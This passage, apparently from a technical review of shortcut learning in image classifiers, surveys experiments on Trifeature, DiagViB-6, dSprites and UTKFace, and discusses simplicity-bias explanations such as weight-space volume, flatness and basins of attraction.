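The representations were identical in every row, so the digit was equally decodable in each. But a linear classifier trained with a perfect shortcut made almost no use of the digit.

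### Networks trained without labels

Shortcuts can also arise when there is no label to predict. In contrastive learning, a network receives two altered versions of the same image, and training makes its outputs for them similar to each other and different from its outputs for other images. The usual loss is

$$\ell = -\log \frac{e^{v\cdot v^+/\tau}}{e^{v\cdot v^+/\tau} + \sum_i e^{v\cdot v_i^-/\tau}}$$

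Here $v$ and $v^+$ are the outputs for the two versions, and the $v_i^-$ are the outputs for other images, known as negatives. The temperature $\tau$ controls how much the most similar negatives count.

Any factor that differs between two images can be used to lower this loss, and one factor may be enough. In *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?*, Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021) prove for an idealised case that a network can reach the lowest possible loss whether it represents a given factor or discards it completely. The loss alone therefore doesn't determine what a network will represent.

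They then trained 33 networks on Trifeature with various settings and measured how decodable each factor was. Networks with a lower loss tended to represent colour better but shape and texture worse. Lowering the temperature, or picking negatives that the network had trouble distinguishing from the original image, made shape and texture more decodable but colour less so. If the hardest negatives have the same colour as the original image, the network can't use colour to separate them and has to use another difference.

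Robinson and colleagues proposed a change to the loss that avoids most of this trade-off. They subtract a small number $\varepsilon$ from the similarity $v\cdot v^+$ and add it to each $v\cdot v_i^-$, which has the same effect as removing some of the differences the network already relies on. Training on the average of the original and modified losses made all three factors easier to decode at each of the three temperatures they tried.

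In these networks texture was always more decodable than shape, the opposite of what Hermann and Lampinen found with the same dataset. Random cropping may explain the difference, since contrastive training normally includes it and Hermann and Lampinen did not crop their images. A crop can cut off most of an outline, but a patch of 10 by 10 pixels is enough to identify any Trifeature texture. The order of cues therefore isn't a fixed property of convolutional networks or of the dataset. Researchers still use Trifeature to study contrastive learning. *SynCo* (2026), for example, pairs Trifeature images to test methods that learn from two inputs at once.

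### Six factors in DiagViB-6

Trifeature has three factors, and Hermann and Lampinen correlated only two pairs of them. *DiagViB-6* (Eulig, Saranrittichai and colleagues, 2021) tested every pairing of six factors: position, hue, lightness, scale, shape and texture. The shapes are MNIST digits. Each value of a factor covers a range, so "red" includes various reds and "4" includes many handwritten 4s. Nine positions, six hues, four levels of lightness, five sizes, ten digits and five textures give 54,000 combinations.

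In each task, the network must name one factor while another serves as the shortcut, which gives 30 pairings. For each pairing, Eulig and colleagues picked three values per factor at random, trained networks on 43,740 images, and repeated this with five different selections of values. They recorded only the networks' answers, so the benchmark measures which factors the networks use.

In the hardest setting, the two factors always vary together, much as in the dSprites experiments of Scimeca and colleagues. Eulig and colleagues call such a correlation a shortcut opportunity. They weaken it with two kinds of counterexample, which they call generalization opportunities:

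- Frequency: 5%, 10% or 20% of the training images break the correlation, and every combination of the two factors occurs at least occasionally.
- Composition: one, two or three of the six missing combinations join the training set, and the test uses only combinations that are still missing.

The table gives a ResNet-18's accuracy on each factor, averaged over the five possible shortcuts. Every test image breaks the original correlation except in the first row, so in the other rows a network that follows a perfect shortcut scores 0% and one that guesses scores about 33%.

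| Training data | Position | Hue | Lightness | Scale | Shape | Texture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correlation | 100% | 100% | 99% | 99% | 100% | 62% |
| Perfect correlation | 100% | 74% | 57% | 33% | 41% | 2% |
| One new combination | 100% | 83% | 71% | 47% | 51% | 8% |
| Two new combinations | 100% | 89% | 76% | 59% | 64% | 17% |
| Three new combinations | 100% | 95% | 86% | 62% | 76% | 19% |
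| 5% exceptions | 100% | 100% | 93% | 93% | 99% | 39% |
| 10% exceptions | 100% | 100% | 96% | 96% | 99% | 47% |
| 20% exceptions | 100% | 100% | 98% | 95% | 99% | 54% |

### Which factors won

The row for perfect correlation comes close to a strict ranking. If the networks always used the higher-ranked factor in each pair, the six averages would be 100%, 80%, 60%, 40%, 20% and 0%. The actual averages are 100%, 74%, 57%, 41%, 33% and 2%. The networks used position over every other factor, which is consistent with the stars-and-moons experiment by Geirhos and colleagues, where the network had also learned location. They also favored hue over shape and shape over texture, as in Hermann and Lampinen's experiment.

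Texture was hard to recognise even without a shortcut, perhaps because it appears only inside the strokes of a digit. This difficulty only partly explains why networks relied on other factors instead. A wider network recognised textures with 86% accuracy when nothing else predicted the label, but with only 2% accuracy when another factor also did.

Eulig and colleagues also took a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, froze its convolutional layers, and trained only the last layer. Its accuracy when the cues are uncorrelated therefore measures how decodable they are. Comparing that accuracy with its results when the cues are correlated can further test whether decodability predicts which cue a network relies on.

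| Factor | Accuracy without correlation | Accuracy with perfect correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Hue | 99% | 85% |
| Lightness | 94% | 72% |
| Shape | 83% | 33% |
| Scale | 74% | 28% |
| Texture | 54% | 10% |
| Position | 99% | 68% |

Five of the six factors come in the same order in both columns. The exception is position, which was as decodable as hue but lost more often. Decodability is therefore a good but incomplete guide to which cue wins here. It measures whether a linear classifier can find a cue at all, and two cues that are both 99% decodable may still differ in how strongly they affect the activations.

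Eulig and colleagues stress that they chose the factor values arbitrarily, so the ranking of factors as shortcuts applies only to this dataset. For example, the three positions were widely separated and so easy to tell apart. If they had been close together, the networks might have relied more on hue than on position.

### Why a few exceptions beat many new combinations

When 5% of the training images (about 2,200) were exceptions, the average accuracy for shape rose from 41% to 99%, and from 0% to 98% with hue as the shortcut. Three new combinations raised the average only to 76%, even though half of the training images would break the original correlation if all combinations were equally common. However, the tests differ in that a network trained with exceptions has seen the test combinations, though rarely, while the compositional test uses combinations that the network has never seen.

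Eulig and colleagues give an example of how a network can fail the compositional test. Suppose that every 2 in the training data is blue, while the 3s and 4s are red or green. A network can classify all the training images by labelling every blue digit a 2 and using shape only to tell 3s from 4s. It then gets every red 2 wrong. In the experiments, varying a factor in the other classes mostly didn't lead the network to ignore that factor in the class where it stayed fixed. Compared with training on perfectly correlated data, the ResNet-18's accuracy on that class changed by 3 points or less for five of the six factors. For lightness it rose by 27 points, with large differences between selections of values.

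Like changing the temperature in contrastive learning, Automatic Shortcut Removal mostly helped networks learn some cues at the expense of others. The method trains a second network to alter the images to make the classifier fail, so that the classifier can't depend on whatever is easiest to alter. Under perfect correlation, it raised average accuracy from 41% to 60% for shape and from 33% to 51% for scale, but lowered it from 74% to 27% for hue. Even without any correlation, accuracy for hue fell from 100% to 77%.

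The effect of counterexamples can also wear off. In a task with four shapes and four textures, Park and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on random textures before introducing a strong correlation between texture and shape. That network classified 81.2% of conflicting images by shape, compared with 5.6% for a network that had the correlation from the start. The benefit was much shorter-lived with textures laid over CIFAR-10 photographs. Networks trained with uninformative textures classified 30.5% of conflicting images correctly, but only 4.7% after one pass through data with a strong texture shortcut. After 48 passes, they classified every conflicting image by texture.

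## 2021–2022: Colour, scale, shape and orientation tied in dSprites

Two factors compete at a time in DiagViB-6. Scimeca and colleagues used dSprites, a collection of generated shapes, to let up to four compete at once.

### The images

Matthey, Higgins and colleagues published the *dSprites* collection in 2017 to test disentangled representations. A representation is disentangled if each of its numbers changes with only one factor, such as a shape's size or its horizontal position. *Early Visual Concept Learning with Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2016) had already used a similar collection, with the same number of images, to train a network without labels to compress and redraw pictures. Checking whether a network has separated the factors requires their true values, which are known for generated images.

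Each image has 64 by 64 pixels and shows a single white shape on a black background.

| Factor | Values |
|---|---|
| Colour | white |
| Shape | square, ellipse, heart |
| Scale | 6 sizes, from half to full |
| Orientation | 40 angles over a full turn |
| Horizontal position | 32 |
| Vertical position | 32 |

Every combination of factor values occurs exactly once, which gives $3 \times 6 \times 40 \times 32 \times 32 = 737{,}280$ images. No factor predicts another in the full dataset, so an experimenter can create any correlation between them by choosing which images to keep.

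Scimeca and colleagues describe the shapes as triangles, squares and ellipses, and their main example is a small blue triangle. The dSprites documentation lists no triangle. Their later papers mention hearts, so the triangle is probably a mistake in the description rather than a sign that they used a different dataset.

### Four cues and three classes

Scimeca and colleagues call their design the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test for Machine Learners (WCST-ML). In the original clinical test, people sort cards by a rule such as colour or shape and have to adapt when the rule changes. The version for networks has a diagonal training set and a test with conflicting cues.

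dSprites has only white shapes, so the study added red, green and blue versions, for a total of 2,949,120 images. Every cue was given the same number of classes, $L$, equal to the number of values of the factor with the fewest. That factor is shape, which has three values, so $L$ is 3. Only three of the four colours are used, and angles are grouped into three intervals. Factors outside the comparison, such as position, vary at random.

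In the training set, class 1 might consist of small red squares in the first interval of angles, class 2 of medium green ellipses in the second, and class 3 of large blue hearts in the third. These are 3 of the 81 possible combinations of four cues with three values each. The test uses all 81 equally often. If $i_k$ is the class that cue $k$ indicates, the unbiased accuracy for that cue is

$$\text{acc}_k = \frac{1}{L^K}\sum_{i_1,\dots,i_K} P\big[f(X_{i_1,\dots,i_K}) = i_k\big]$$

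where $K$ is the number of cues and $X_{i_1,\dots,i_K}$ is a random image with those factor values.

With only colour and shape there are nine combinations. A network that follows colour gives these answers:

| | Square (class 1) | Ellipse (class 2) | Heart (class 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red (class 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Green (class 2) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Blue (class 3) | 3 | 3 | 3 |

All nine of the network's answers match the colour. Three of them, on the diagonal, also match the shape, so the network scores 100% for colour and 33.3% for shape. The 33.3% is not evidence that the network can recognise shapes, because it scores zero for shape on the six combinations missing from training.

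A high score for one cue also limits the scores for the others. If a network gets colour right in a share $c$ of the test, its score for any other cue can't exceed $\tfrac{1}{3} + (1-c)$. A network that scores 95% for colour can score at most 38.3% for shape.

A test image can separate two cues but not all four, because the cues can point to only three classes, so at least two of the four must share a class.

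| What the four cues indicate | Combinations out of 81 |
|---|---|
| All the same class | 3 |
| Three one class, one another | 24 |
| Two one class, two another | 18 |
| Two the same class, the other two one each | 36 |

Each cue indicates a class that no other cue does in 24 of the 81 combinations, and only there does an answer that matches it rule out the other three as the basis for that answer. Average scores over the whole test still identify a network that follows one cue perfectly. Mixed strategies are harder to recognise. Two such strategies would be perfect on the diagonal and score equally for every cue across the whole test. A network that always picked the class indicated by the most cues, breaking ties at random, would score 59.3% for each cue, and one that followed a randomly chosen cue for each image would score 50%.

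### Colour first in all three networks

Scimeca and colleagues trained three kinds of network, each ten times from different starting weights. One was a feed-forward network with five hidden layers, which receives the pixels as a plain list. The second was ResNet20, a convolutional network. The third was a vision transformer (ViT), which cuts the image into patches of 8 by 8 pixels and uses attention to combine information across them.

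All three networks relied far more on colour than on the other cues, with an unbiased accuracy near 100% for colour. In the feed-forward network and the ViT, the other three cues scored about 33.3%, the value for a network that uses colour alone. ResNet20 relied on colour slightly less and made some use of scale, shape and orientation, in decreasing order. Because its colour score was so high, the differences between those three cues must have been small.

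To compare the other cues without colour, Scimeca and colleagues repeated the experiment with colours assigned at random. Scale then ranked first, and the order of the remaining cues did not change. The results varied little between runs.

Two later papers tried to make networks rely less on colour. In *Leveraging Diffusion Disentangled Representations to Mitigate Shortcuts in Underspecified Visual Tasks*, Scimeca, Rubinstein and colleagues (2023) trained 100 ResNet-18 networks on the diagonal set, and all 100 scored highest for colour. The researchers then added a penalty that made the networks disagree with each other on a second set of images, in which the cues were no longer tied together. These images came from either the original data or an image generator. Scimeca, Rubinstein and colleagues repeated this with new runs in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with Diffusion Counterfactuals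 and Diverse Ensembles* (2023).

The two papers report 20 such ensembles, with five kinds of penalty and both sources of images. In every ensemble, most networks still followed colour, and scale was the next most common cue. Shape and orientation had no consistent order. The penalty also made the networks less accurate. In the ensemble where 15% of the networks scored highest for scale and 12% for shape, average accuracy on ordinary diagonal images was only 58.3%, so some of those networks had probably not adopted any cue clearly. The ensembles therefore support second place for scale, but they provide little evidence about whether shape or orientation comes third.

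### The same design with faces

Scimeca and colleagues compared age, gender and ethnicity using UTKFace, a collection of face photographs. They used two classes for every cue because the dataset labels gender with two values.

All three kinds of network relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age, although no cue dominated as colour had in dSprites. The feed-forward network's results varied more between runs, but the order was the same. Without ethnicity among the competing cues, the networks relied most on gender.

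Scimeca and colleagues conclude that networks tend to rely on skin colour. Their experiment doesn't isolate skin colour, because ethnicity labels also correlate with other facial features. Their later test on CelebA is more direct. They made pale skin and an oval face both predict the label, and all 100 of their ordinarily trained networks scored higher for pale skin. But this test compares skin colour with only one other cue, and even people find it hard to judge whether a face is oval.

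Age is at a disadvantage as a cue because faces close to a class boundary are hard to tell apart. Scimeca and colleagues divided ages into intervals with equal numbers of images. If a boundary were at 30, a person's true age would predict the class perfectly, but nobody can reliably tell a face of 29 from one of 31. A network that followed age would therefore make more training errors than one that followed an easily visible cue, so ERM alone would favour the visible cue. A control run in which only age predicted the label would show how large this disadvantage is.

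### Confounds in the shapes

Orientation has a similar problem in dSprites. *Soft-Constrained Optimization of Latent Space in Variational Autoencoders* (2026) explains that a square looks the same after a quarter turn, an ellipse after a half turn, and a heart only after a full turn. Without a correction, many orientation labels could not be read from the image. Scimeca and colleagues therefore gave squares at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees the same orientation label, and treated other symmetries the same way.

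Another remedy is to discard most of the angles. *Equivariant Disentangled Transformation for Domain Generalization under Combination Shift* (2022) keeps only angles from 0 to 90 degrees, which leaves 184,320 images. *DSReg* (2026) still limits rotation to a quarter turn for the same reason.

Neither remedy makes orientation equally easy to read for each shape. After relabelling, squares only have angles below 90 degrees, so three classes that exist for every shape must fit into a quarter turn. If the boundaries are at 30 and 60 degrees, squares at 1 and 89 degrees fall in the first and third classes, although they look the same after a turn of only 2 degrees. Two hearts at those angles differ by 88 degrees. Orientation may have ranked last partly because of such cases.

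Deleting repeated images doesn't solve the problem either. In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with Diffusion Counterfactuals and Diverse Ensembles*, Scimeca and colleagues removed duplicates from the coloured dataset and lost only 2.9% of the images, leaving 2,862,824. If the angles matched the shapes' symmetries exactly, about 42% of the images would be duplicates. The spacing of the angles probably explains the difference. The documentation gives 40 angles from 0 to a full turn. If they are evenly spaced and include both ends, the first and last angles produce the same image, which makes 2.5% of the images duplicates. A quarter turn is then 9.75 steps, so no two angles are exactly a quarter turn apart. Squares about a quarter turn apart usually differ in a few edge pixels, so most of the ambiguity remains after duplicates are removed.

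Pixel area confounds both scale and shape. *The Data Manifold under the Microscope* (2026) re-rendered the shapes because the originals have jagged edges, especially after rotation and rescaling. Its ellipse is twice as long as it is wide, so an ellipse as long as the square's side would cover 39% of the square's area.

The effect depends on which shape is paired with which size. Suppose the training data contain ellipses at the two smallest sizes and squares at the two largest. The ellipses cover 10–14% of the area of a full-size square and the squares cover 81–100%, so counting pixels separates the two classes perfectly, without recognising outlines. If the training data pair large ellipses with small squares instead, the areas are 32–39% and 25–36%. These ranges overlap, so counting pixels is nearly useless. A network that had learned to count pixels from the first pairing would probably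 give the large ellipse and the small square the same answer in the test, so it would follow neither shape nor scale.

A white shape fills the red, green and blue channels, while a red one fills only the red channel, so white gives three times the total intensity at the same size. A half-size white square has three quarters of the total intensity of a full-size red one. The sample images in the later papers include white, so total intensity was an additional cue there, one that depends on both colour and size. This cue can't explain why the networks favoured colour, however, because a network with a colour score near 100% must also distinguish the other two colours, which have equal intensity.

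The classes also differ in how much they vary internally and how far apart they are. Each colour class contains one exact colour, whereas an orientation class contains several angles. For scale, both depend largely on how the six sizes are reduced to three classes. Grouping them in pairs puts sizes 0.6 and 0.7 in different classes, although in the re-rendered version, where a full-size square is 20 pixels wide, those squares are 12 and 14 pixels wide. Keeping only 0.5, 0.7 and 1.0 would separate the classes much more. The original paper describes picking a subset of values when a factor has too many, and *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with Diffusion Counterfactuals and Diverse Ensembles* describes grouping them into ranges.

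The ten runs differed in their starting weights, so the small spread between them shows that the order is stable for given classes, but not whether it would hold for other choices of values. Eulig and colleagues had drawn five different selections of values for each pair of factors, which also tests whether the order depends on the selection.

*The Information Geometry of Representation Formation* (2026) avoids several of these confounds. It uses only hearts, which removes the symmetries and the differences in area between shapes, and divides scale and both positions into four classes of equal width. To compare how strongly a network's internal state responds to each factor, it moves the factor one step up and one step down, then divides the network's response by half the distance between the two images' pixel values, so that a factor doesn't score higher merely because one step of it changes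 more pixels. But it can't replace the original test, because shape can't be a cue when every image is a heart, and the experiment leaves out colour and doesn't use orientation as a task.

Colour's lead is too large for any of these confounds to explain. The order of scale and shape is less certain, and shape came ahead of scale in Scimeca and colleagues' own measurements of how far networks can be disturbed before they stop using a cue.

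### What equal predictivity leaves unequal

All four cues predict the training label perfectly, but a network has to do very different amounts of work to read them. Let $R$, $G$ and $B$ be the sums of the three colour channels over the whole image. If the colours are white, red and green, the largest of these scores gives the right one:

$$s_{\text{white}} = B, \qquad s_{\text{red}} = R - B, \qquad s_{\text{green}} = G - B$$

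This works for every shape, size, angle and position, and it needs no hidden layer. Colour was similarly easy to compute in the two-class Colored MNIST. Orientation has no such formula, because turning a shape barely changes its total intensity and the shape can be anywhere in the image.

The cues also change the image by different amounts. Take a red square 20 pixels wide, which covers 400 pixels:

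| Change | Pixel values that change |
|---|---|
| Red to green | 800 |
| Full size to half size | 300 |
| Square to an equally long ellipse | about 243 |
| Turn by 30 degrees | about 124 |

This order matches the networks' order of preference for the cues, but it depends on the steps chosen. For example, shrinking the square to 0.8 of its full size changes only 144 values, fewer than replacing it with an ellipse.

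Burgess, Higgins and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE*, found a similar order in a task without classes. Their model receives the true factor values of a dSprites image, sends them through a noisy channel of limited capacity, and redraws the image from what arrives. They gradually raised the capacity and recorded which factors the model sent first. Below about 5 nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits), it sent only position. Scale followed at about 6 nats. The redrawn images showed the correct shape at 15.4 nats and the correct rotation at 23.8.

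Burgess and colleagues explain this by how much each factor improves accuracy. If the model draws a shape a few pixels away from its true position, most of the picture is wrong, whereas a wrong angle affects mainly the edges. Scale, shape and orientation come in the same order as in the classifiers, though three items would match by chance one time in six. The model also received the factors directly instead of having to extract them from an image. Its order therefore reflects how much each factor affects the pixels, which may be only part of what matters to a classifier.

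Scimeca and colleagues varied position at random in the main experiment, so their results can't show whether colour would have beaten it. The comparison would have been interesting because position beat every other factor in DiagViB-6 and was the first factor that Burgess and colleagues' model encoded. Moving the red square by its own width also changes 800 pixel values, as many as changing its colour.

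### Whether the order depends on the architecture

Scimeca and colleagues take the agreement between their three kinds of network as evidence that the preference depends on the cues and not on the architecture. Later experiments support the weaker claim that different architectures can learn the same shortcut. How strongly they rely on it varies, and which architecture is worst affected depends on the task.

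In *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers*, Suhail and Sethi (2025) added a white patch of 4 by 4 pixels to the training images of four standard datasets, including MNIST and CIFAR-10, in a different location for each class. They then compared accuracy on test images with and without the patch. Without it, accuracy dropped most for ViTs, less for fully connected networks, and least for convolutional networks. Higher learning rates made the drop in accuracy larger.

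A shorter paper with the same title, by Suhail, Goel and Sethi (2026), also tests ViTs without positional encodings, the inputs that encode where each part of the image belongs. According to the abstract, these ViTs ignore the real image content almost entirely, but according to the results section, they come close to convolutional networks, and positional encodings are responsible for ViTs' reliance on the patch. That explanation is plausible for a shortcut that consists of a location, but it wouldn't necessarily apply to colour or texture. The test also removes the patch instead of moving it to another class's location, so it measures how well networks perform without the shortcut but never puts the two cues in conflict.

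Park and colleagues found a different ranking when texture was the shortcut. In their task with four shapes and four textures, a small convolutional network and a small ViT behaved almost alike, following texture in 87.9% and 93.7% of images with conflicting cues, respectively. With textured digits, however, the attention-based network relied on the shortcut much less. After training in which texture always matched the digit, it named the digit correctly in 48.0% of conflicting images, compared with 3.2% for the convolutional network. On photographs, *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) reports that a ViT relied on shape, texture and colour in much the same way as a modern version of ResNet-50.

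Changing only the activation function, the nonlinear function that each unit of a network applies to its input, can also alter the preference. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* with pairs of MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, much like those of Shah and colleagues. Fully connected networks with ReLU, a common activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero, used only the digit, and their accuracy was at chance (10%) when only the photograph was informative.

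Teney and colleagues then searched for activation functions that improve accuracy on one half or the other. The function optimised for photographs made the networks rely more on the photograph, even though the training images and the arrangement of layers stayed the same. To find it, they needed validation images in which the photograph predicted the label and the digit did not, so the method requires knowing which cue to favour. But accuracy on the photographs stayed below that of a network trained with the photograph as the only cue, and with enough training the networks went back to relying mainly on the digit.

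## 2021–2026: Whether simple cues win because more parameter settings encode them

In the dSprites experiments, all four cues predicted the label perfectly, yet colour won in every architecture. Scimeca and colleagues explain this by counting weight settings. A network with $D$ adjustable numbers is a point in a $D$-dimensional space, and a great many points fit the diagonal training set equally well. If most of them encode a colour rule, a training procedure that stops at a more or less arbitrary one will usually stop at colour. Their explanation has four steps:

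1. A cue is as complex as the simplest function that labels the training images by that cue.
2. Simple functions occupy far more of the weight space than complex ones.
3. Among the weight settings that fit the diagonal set, those that follow a simple cue are therefore the most common.
4. Training is more likely to reach a common kind of solution than a rare one.

### The bound behind the second step

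The second step comes from Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*. They draw a network's weights at random and ask how probable each function $f$ is. The answer has an upper limit:

$$P(f) \le 2^{-a\tilde K(f)+b}$$

Here $\tilde K(f)$ estimates the Kolmogorov complexity of $f$, the length of the shortest program that produces its outputs. No algorithm can compute the exact value, so researchers use substitutes, such as how well the list of outputs compresses. The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the network but not on the function. If $a$ is 1, each extra bit of complexity halves the limit.

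The bound holds because a probable function has a short description. One can specify $f$ by describing the network and giving the position of $f$ in a list of the network's functions, ordered from most to least probable. This takes few bits if $f$ is near the top and the network is easy to describe. The bound also requires many more weight settings than functions, a nonlinear network, and outputs that don't mostly look random. Valle Pérez and colleagues call this last condition the least understood.

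The formula proves that any function a network strongly favours must be simple, but not that the network favours simple functions. The evidence for an actual bias comes from experiments. A small network with seven yes-or-no inputs can compute almost any of $2^{128}$ functions. If all were equally likely, ten billion random draws would almost certainly not repeat one. But some functions recurred often, and all the frequent ones were simple. The frequencies fit a curve on which the most common function has a probability of about 1.1%.

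The bound doesn't establish that simple cues take up more of the weight space, because it limits only the probability of a single function. Many functions can follow the same cue on the training images and differ elsewhere, and the cue's share of the weight space is the sum of their shares. A complex cue could in principle have as large a share as a simple one if enough functions follow it, even though each is less probable.

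The fourth step also assumes that training picks almost uniformly from the weight settings with zero training error, an assumption Valle Pérez and colleagues state informally. In the small network, training found functions at roughly the frequencies expected from random sampling. But the researchers tested Adam, a common training algorithm, and a modified version of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), because plain SGD didn't reach zero error on this task. In larger networks, the weights after SGD had about a tenth of the variance of the random weights in their calculations. The researchers suggest that SGD may favour better solutions than random sampling would.

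### Flatness, basins and paths

To test the third step, Scimeca and colleagues needed networks that follow each cue, but training on the diagonal set nearly always produces networks that follow colour. They instead trained networks on all combinations of factor values, with labels assigned by one chosen cue. They trained the colour networks this way too, to keep the amount of data equal. All these networks also fit the diagonal set, because the cues agree there. The researchers made three kinds of measurement, all on ResNet20.

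The first concerns flatness, or how slowly the loss on the diagonal set rises as the weights move away from a solution. In plots along two random directions, the surface was flat and wide around colour networks and narrow around orientation networks. They also estimated the curvature,

$$\kappa \approx \frac{1}{\epsilon^2}\Big(\mathbb{E}_r\big[\mathcal{L}(\theta+\epsilon r)\big]-\mathcal{L}(\theta)\Big)$$

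which is the average rise in loss after a step of length $\epsilon$ in a random direction $r$, divided by $\epsilon^2$. Only orientation stood out clearly from the other cues. On the face photographs the steepest surface belonged to gender, although networks preferred gender to age.

Flatness also depends partly on how the weights are scaled. In a ReLU network, doubling the weights going into a layer and halving those coming out leaves every output the same, but a change to the weights of a fixed size then has a different effect. Valle Pérez and colleagues cite earlier work showing that such rescaling can make a flat solution sharp.

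The second measurement perturbs a network's weights at random and retrains it for 50 passes through the data. The smallest perturbation that makes the network stop relying on its cue measures the size of that cue's basin of attraction. Networks that relied on colour returned to it even after large perturbations, while the others shifted towards colour as the perturbation grew. From largest to smallest, the basins were colour, shape, scale and orientation. This differs from the networks' order of preference only in swapping scale and shape, but a random order would come at least this close one time in six. For the faces, the basin order matched the preferences, but the retrained networks didn't yet rely clearly on one cue after 50 passes.

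A more basic problem is that the basin's boundary depends on where training ends up. Colour would therefore have the largest basin even if the training algorithm favoured it for a reason unrelated to the number of colour solutions.

For the third measurement, Scimeca and colleagues connected a preferred solution $\theta_p$ to a less preferred one $\theta_a$ by a curve:

$$\theta(t) = (1-t)^2\,\theta_p + 2t(1-t)\,\theta_m + t^2\,\theta_a$$

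They looked for a middle point $\theta_m$ that keeps the loss on the diagonal set near zero along the whole curve. The network must switch cues somewhere along the curve, and it generally did so once and quickly. Between colour and orientation, it switched only near the orientation end. This fits the idea that colour solutions are more abundant, but the evidence comes from a single curve through a very high-dimensional space, and the curve's middle point was itself chosen by optimisation.

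None of these measurements gives a volume. In a space of 1,000 dimensions, a region 10% wider than another in every direction has about $10^{41}$ times the volume, so a small error in width produces a huge error in volume. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) estimates volume more directly, as the probability that random initial weights land in the region around a trained network where its behaviour barely changes. The same estimate for colour and orientation networks would be a better test, although it would still miss solutions elsewhere in the weight space.

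All three measurements have a problem because the less preferred solutions came from training on every combination of cues. That training teaches a network to follow orientation even when colour, scale and shape all indicate other labels. A network can fit the diagonal set without learning this, so there may be many other orientation solutions for that set, with different surroundings in parameter space.

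### How many parameters each cue needs

Scimeca and colleagues estimated each cue's complexity using versions of ResNet20 with different numbers of channels (the parallel feature maps in each layer). They took the parameter count of the smallest version that could label the training images by that cue with less than 1% error.

| Cue | Place in preference order | Place in basin order | Parameters needed |
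|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 1 | 1 | 1,200 |
| Scale | 2 | 3 | 4,600 |
| Shape | 3 | 2 | 17,600 |
| Orientation | 4 | 4 | over 273,000 |

The complexity order matches the preference order exactly, which would happen by chance one time in 24.

The individual numbers are coarse. The first three differ by factors of about four, as expected if the number of channels doubled each time. The last is about the size of a standard ResNet20, which starts with 16 channels. If the smaller networks were made by repeatedly halving that number, the one that learned colour would have started with a single channel. In that case, 1,200 is the smallest size this scaling allows, and colour, which a network can read without a hidden layer, could need far fewer parameters. No network in the range learned orientation, perhaps partly because squares have ambiguous orientation labels, which a network would have to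 memorise.

The estimates also depend on the network family. A convolutional network applies the same small filters at every position, so it can recognise a shape anywhere in the image with few extra weights, which a fully connected network cannot do. Scimeca and colleagues found much the same preferences in fully connected networks and vision transformers, but they estimated complexity only in ResNet20.

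This explanation is also somewhat circular. A small network might be able to represent a cue that training fails to find, so the parameter counts partly measure how easily gradient training learns each cue, which is close to what they are meant to explain.

### Random weights without training

A cleaner test of the second step uses networks that nobody has trained. Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, drew random weights for many architectures and computed each network's output on a grid of inputs. One of their complexity measures is the average frequency of the waves that make up the resulting function,

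$$C(f) = \frac{\sum_k k\,\tilde f(k)}{\sum_k \tilde f(k)}$$

where $\tilde f(k)$ is the strength of the wave with frequency $k$. Smooth functions score low and jagged ones high.

Nearly all ReLU networks with random weights computed simple functions, whatever their depth or the size of their weights. With tanh or sine activations, complexity rose steeply with depth and weight size. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, kept complexity low, while multiplying activations together raised it. The number of units per layer made no difference. The bias towards simple functions therefore comes from particular components. An architecture built without this bias, which gives all frequencies equal weight, was practically useless for learning.

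They then tested whether the bias of untrained networks predicts which cue trained networks use. Each image showed a digit beside a coloured band, and the label was a number that rose with both the digit and the colour's intensity. The networks had an adjustable multiplier $\alpha$ inside each activation function, $\phi(\alpha(Wx+b))$. With tanh, Gaussian or sine activations, raising $\alpha$ made untrained networks more complex. After training, networks with a small $\alpha$ relied on colour. Accuracy on the digit was highest at an intermediate $\alpha$ and fell at larger values.

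This is the evidence for the theory that comes closest to the choice between colour and shape. The gradient for $W$ also contains the factor $\alpha$, so changing $\alpha$ may change how training proceeds, which means this isn't quite a pure test of the weight space. Teney and colleagues say their results don't rule out an additional bias from gradient descent, which can reach complex functions that random sampling would almost never find.

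The bias that produces shortcuts may be hard to give up. Teney and colleagues searched for better activation functions in 2025. One search, on ordinary image classification, started from ReLU and ended close to GELU, a widely used smooth relative of ReLU, with hardly any improvement in accuracy.

### Guessing weights until they fit

Researchers can test the fourth step, from the abundance of parameter settings to the outcome of training, by drawing weights at random until a network fits the training data, then comparing it with trained networks. In 2022, Chiang and colleagues reported that the two kinds of network were about equally accurate on new data. They proposed the volume hypothesis, that solutions which generalise well occupy much more of the weight space than those which don't.

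Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the comparison with 16 MNIST images of 0s and 7s. Networks found by guessing weights at random averaged 82.8% accuracy on test images. SGD averaged 83.6% with the starting weights that Chiang and colleagues used, but 96.3% with standard ones. The original starting weights were so large that training practically stopped once the network fitted the data. With standard starting weights, SGD found networks that were unusually accurate among those with zero training error, which contradicts the assumption that SGD samples such networks almost uniformly.

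Guessing weights is feasible only for tiny datasets. For larger ones, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, used a sampling method from statistical physics. They studied networks whose weights are all $+1$ or $-1$ and estimated how many weight settings with perfect training accuracy have each level of test accuracy. The table shows the results for their smallest network on MNIST.

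| Training images | Most common test accuracy among random solutions | Gradient descent | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 points |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 points |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 points |

Pakman and colleagues conclude that the advantage of gradient training generally shrinks as the data grow. The gap does shrink in percentage points, but the ratio of errors does not always fall. Random solutions made 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent with 30 images and 2.2 times as many with 600. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. It is an open question whether the two methods would reach the same error rate on a dataset of ordinary size.

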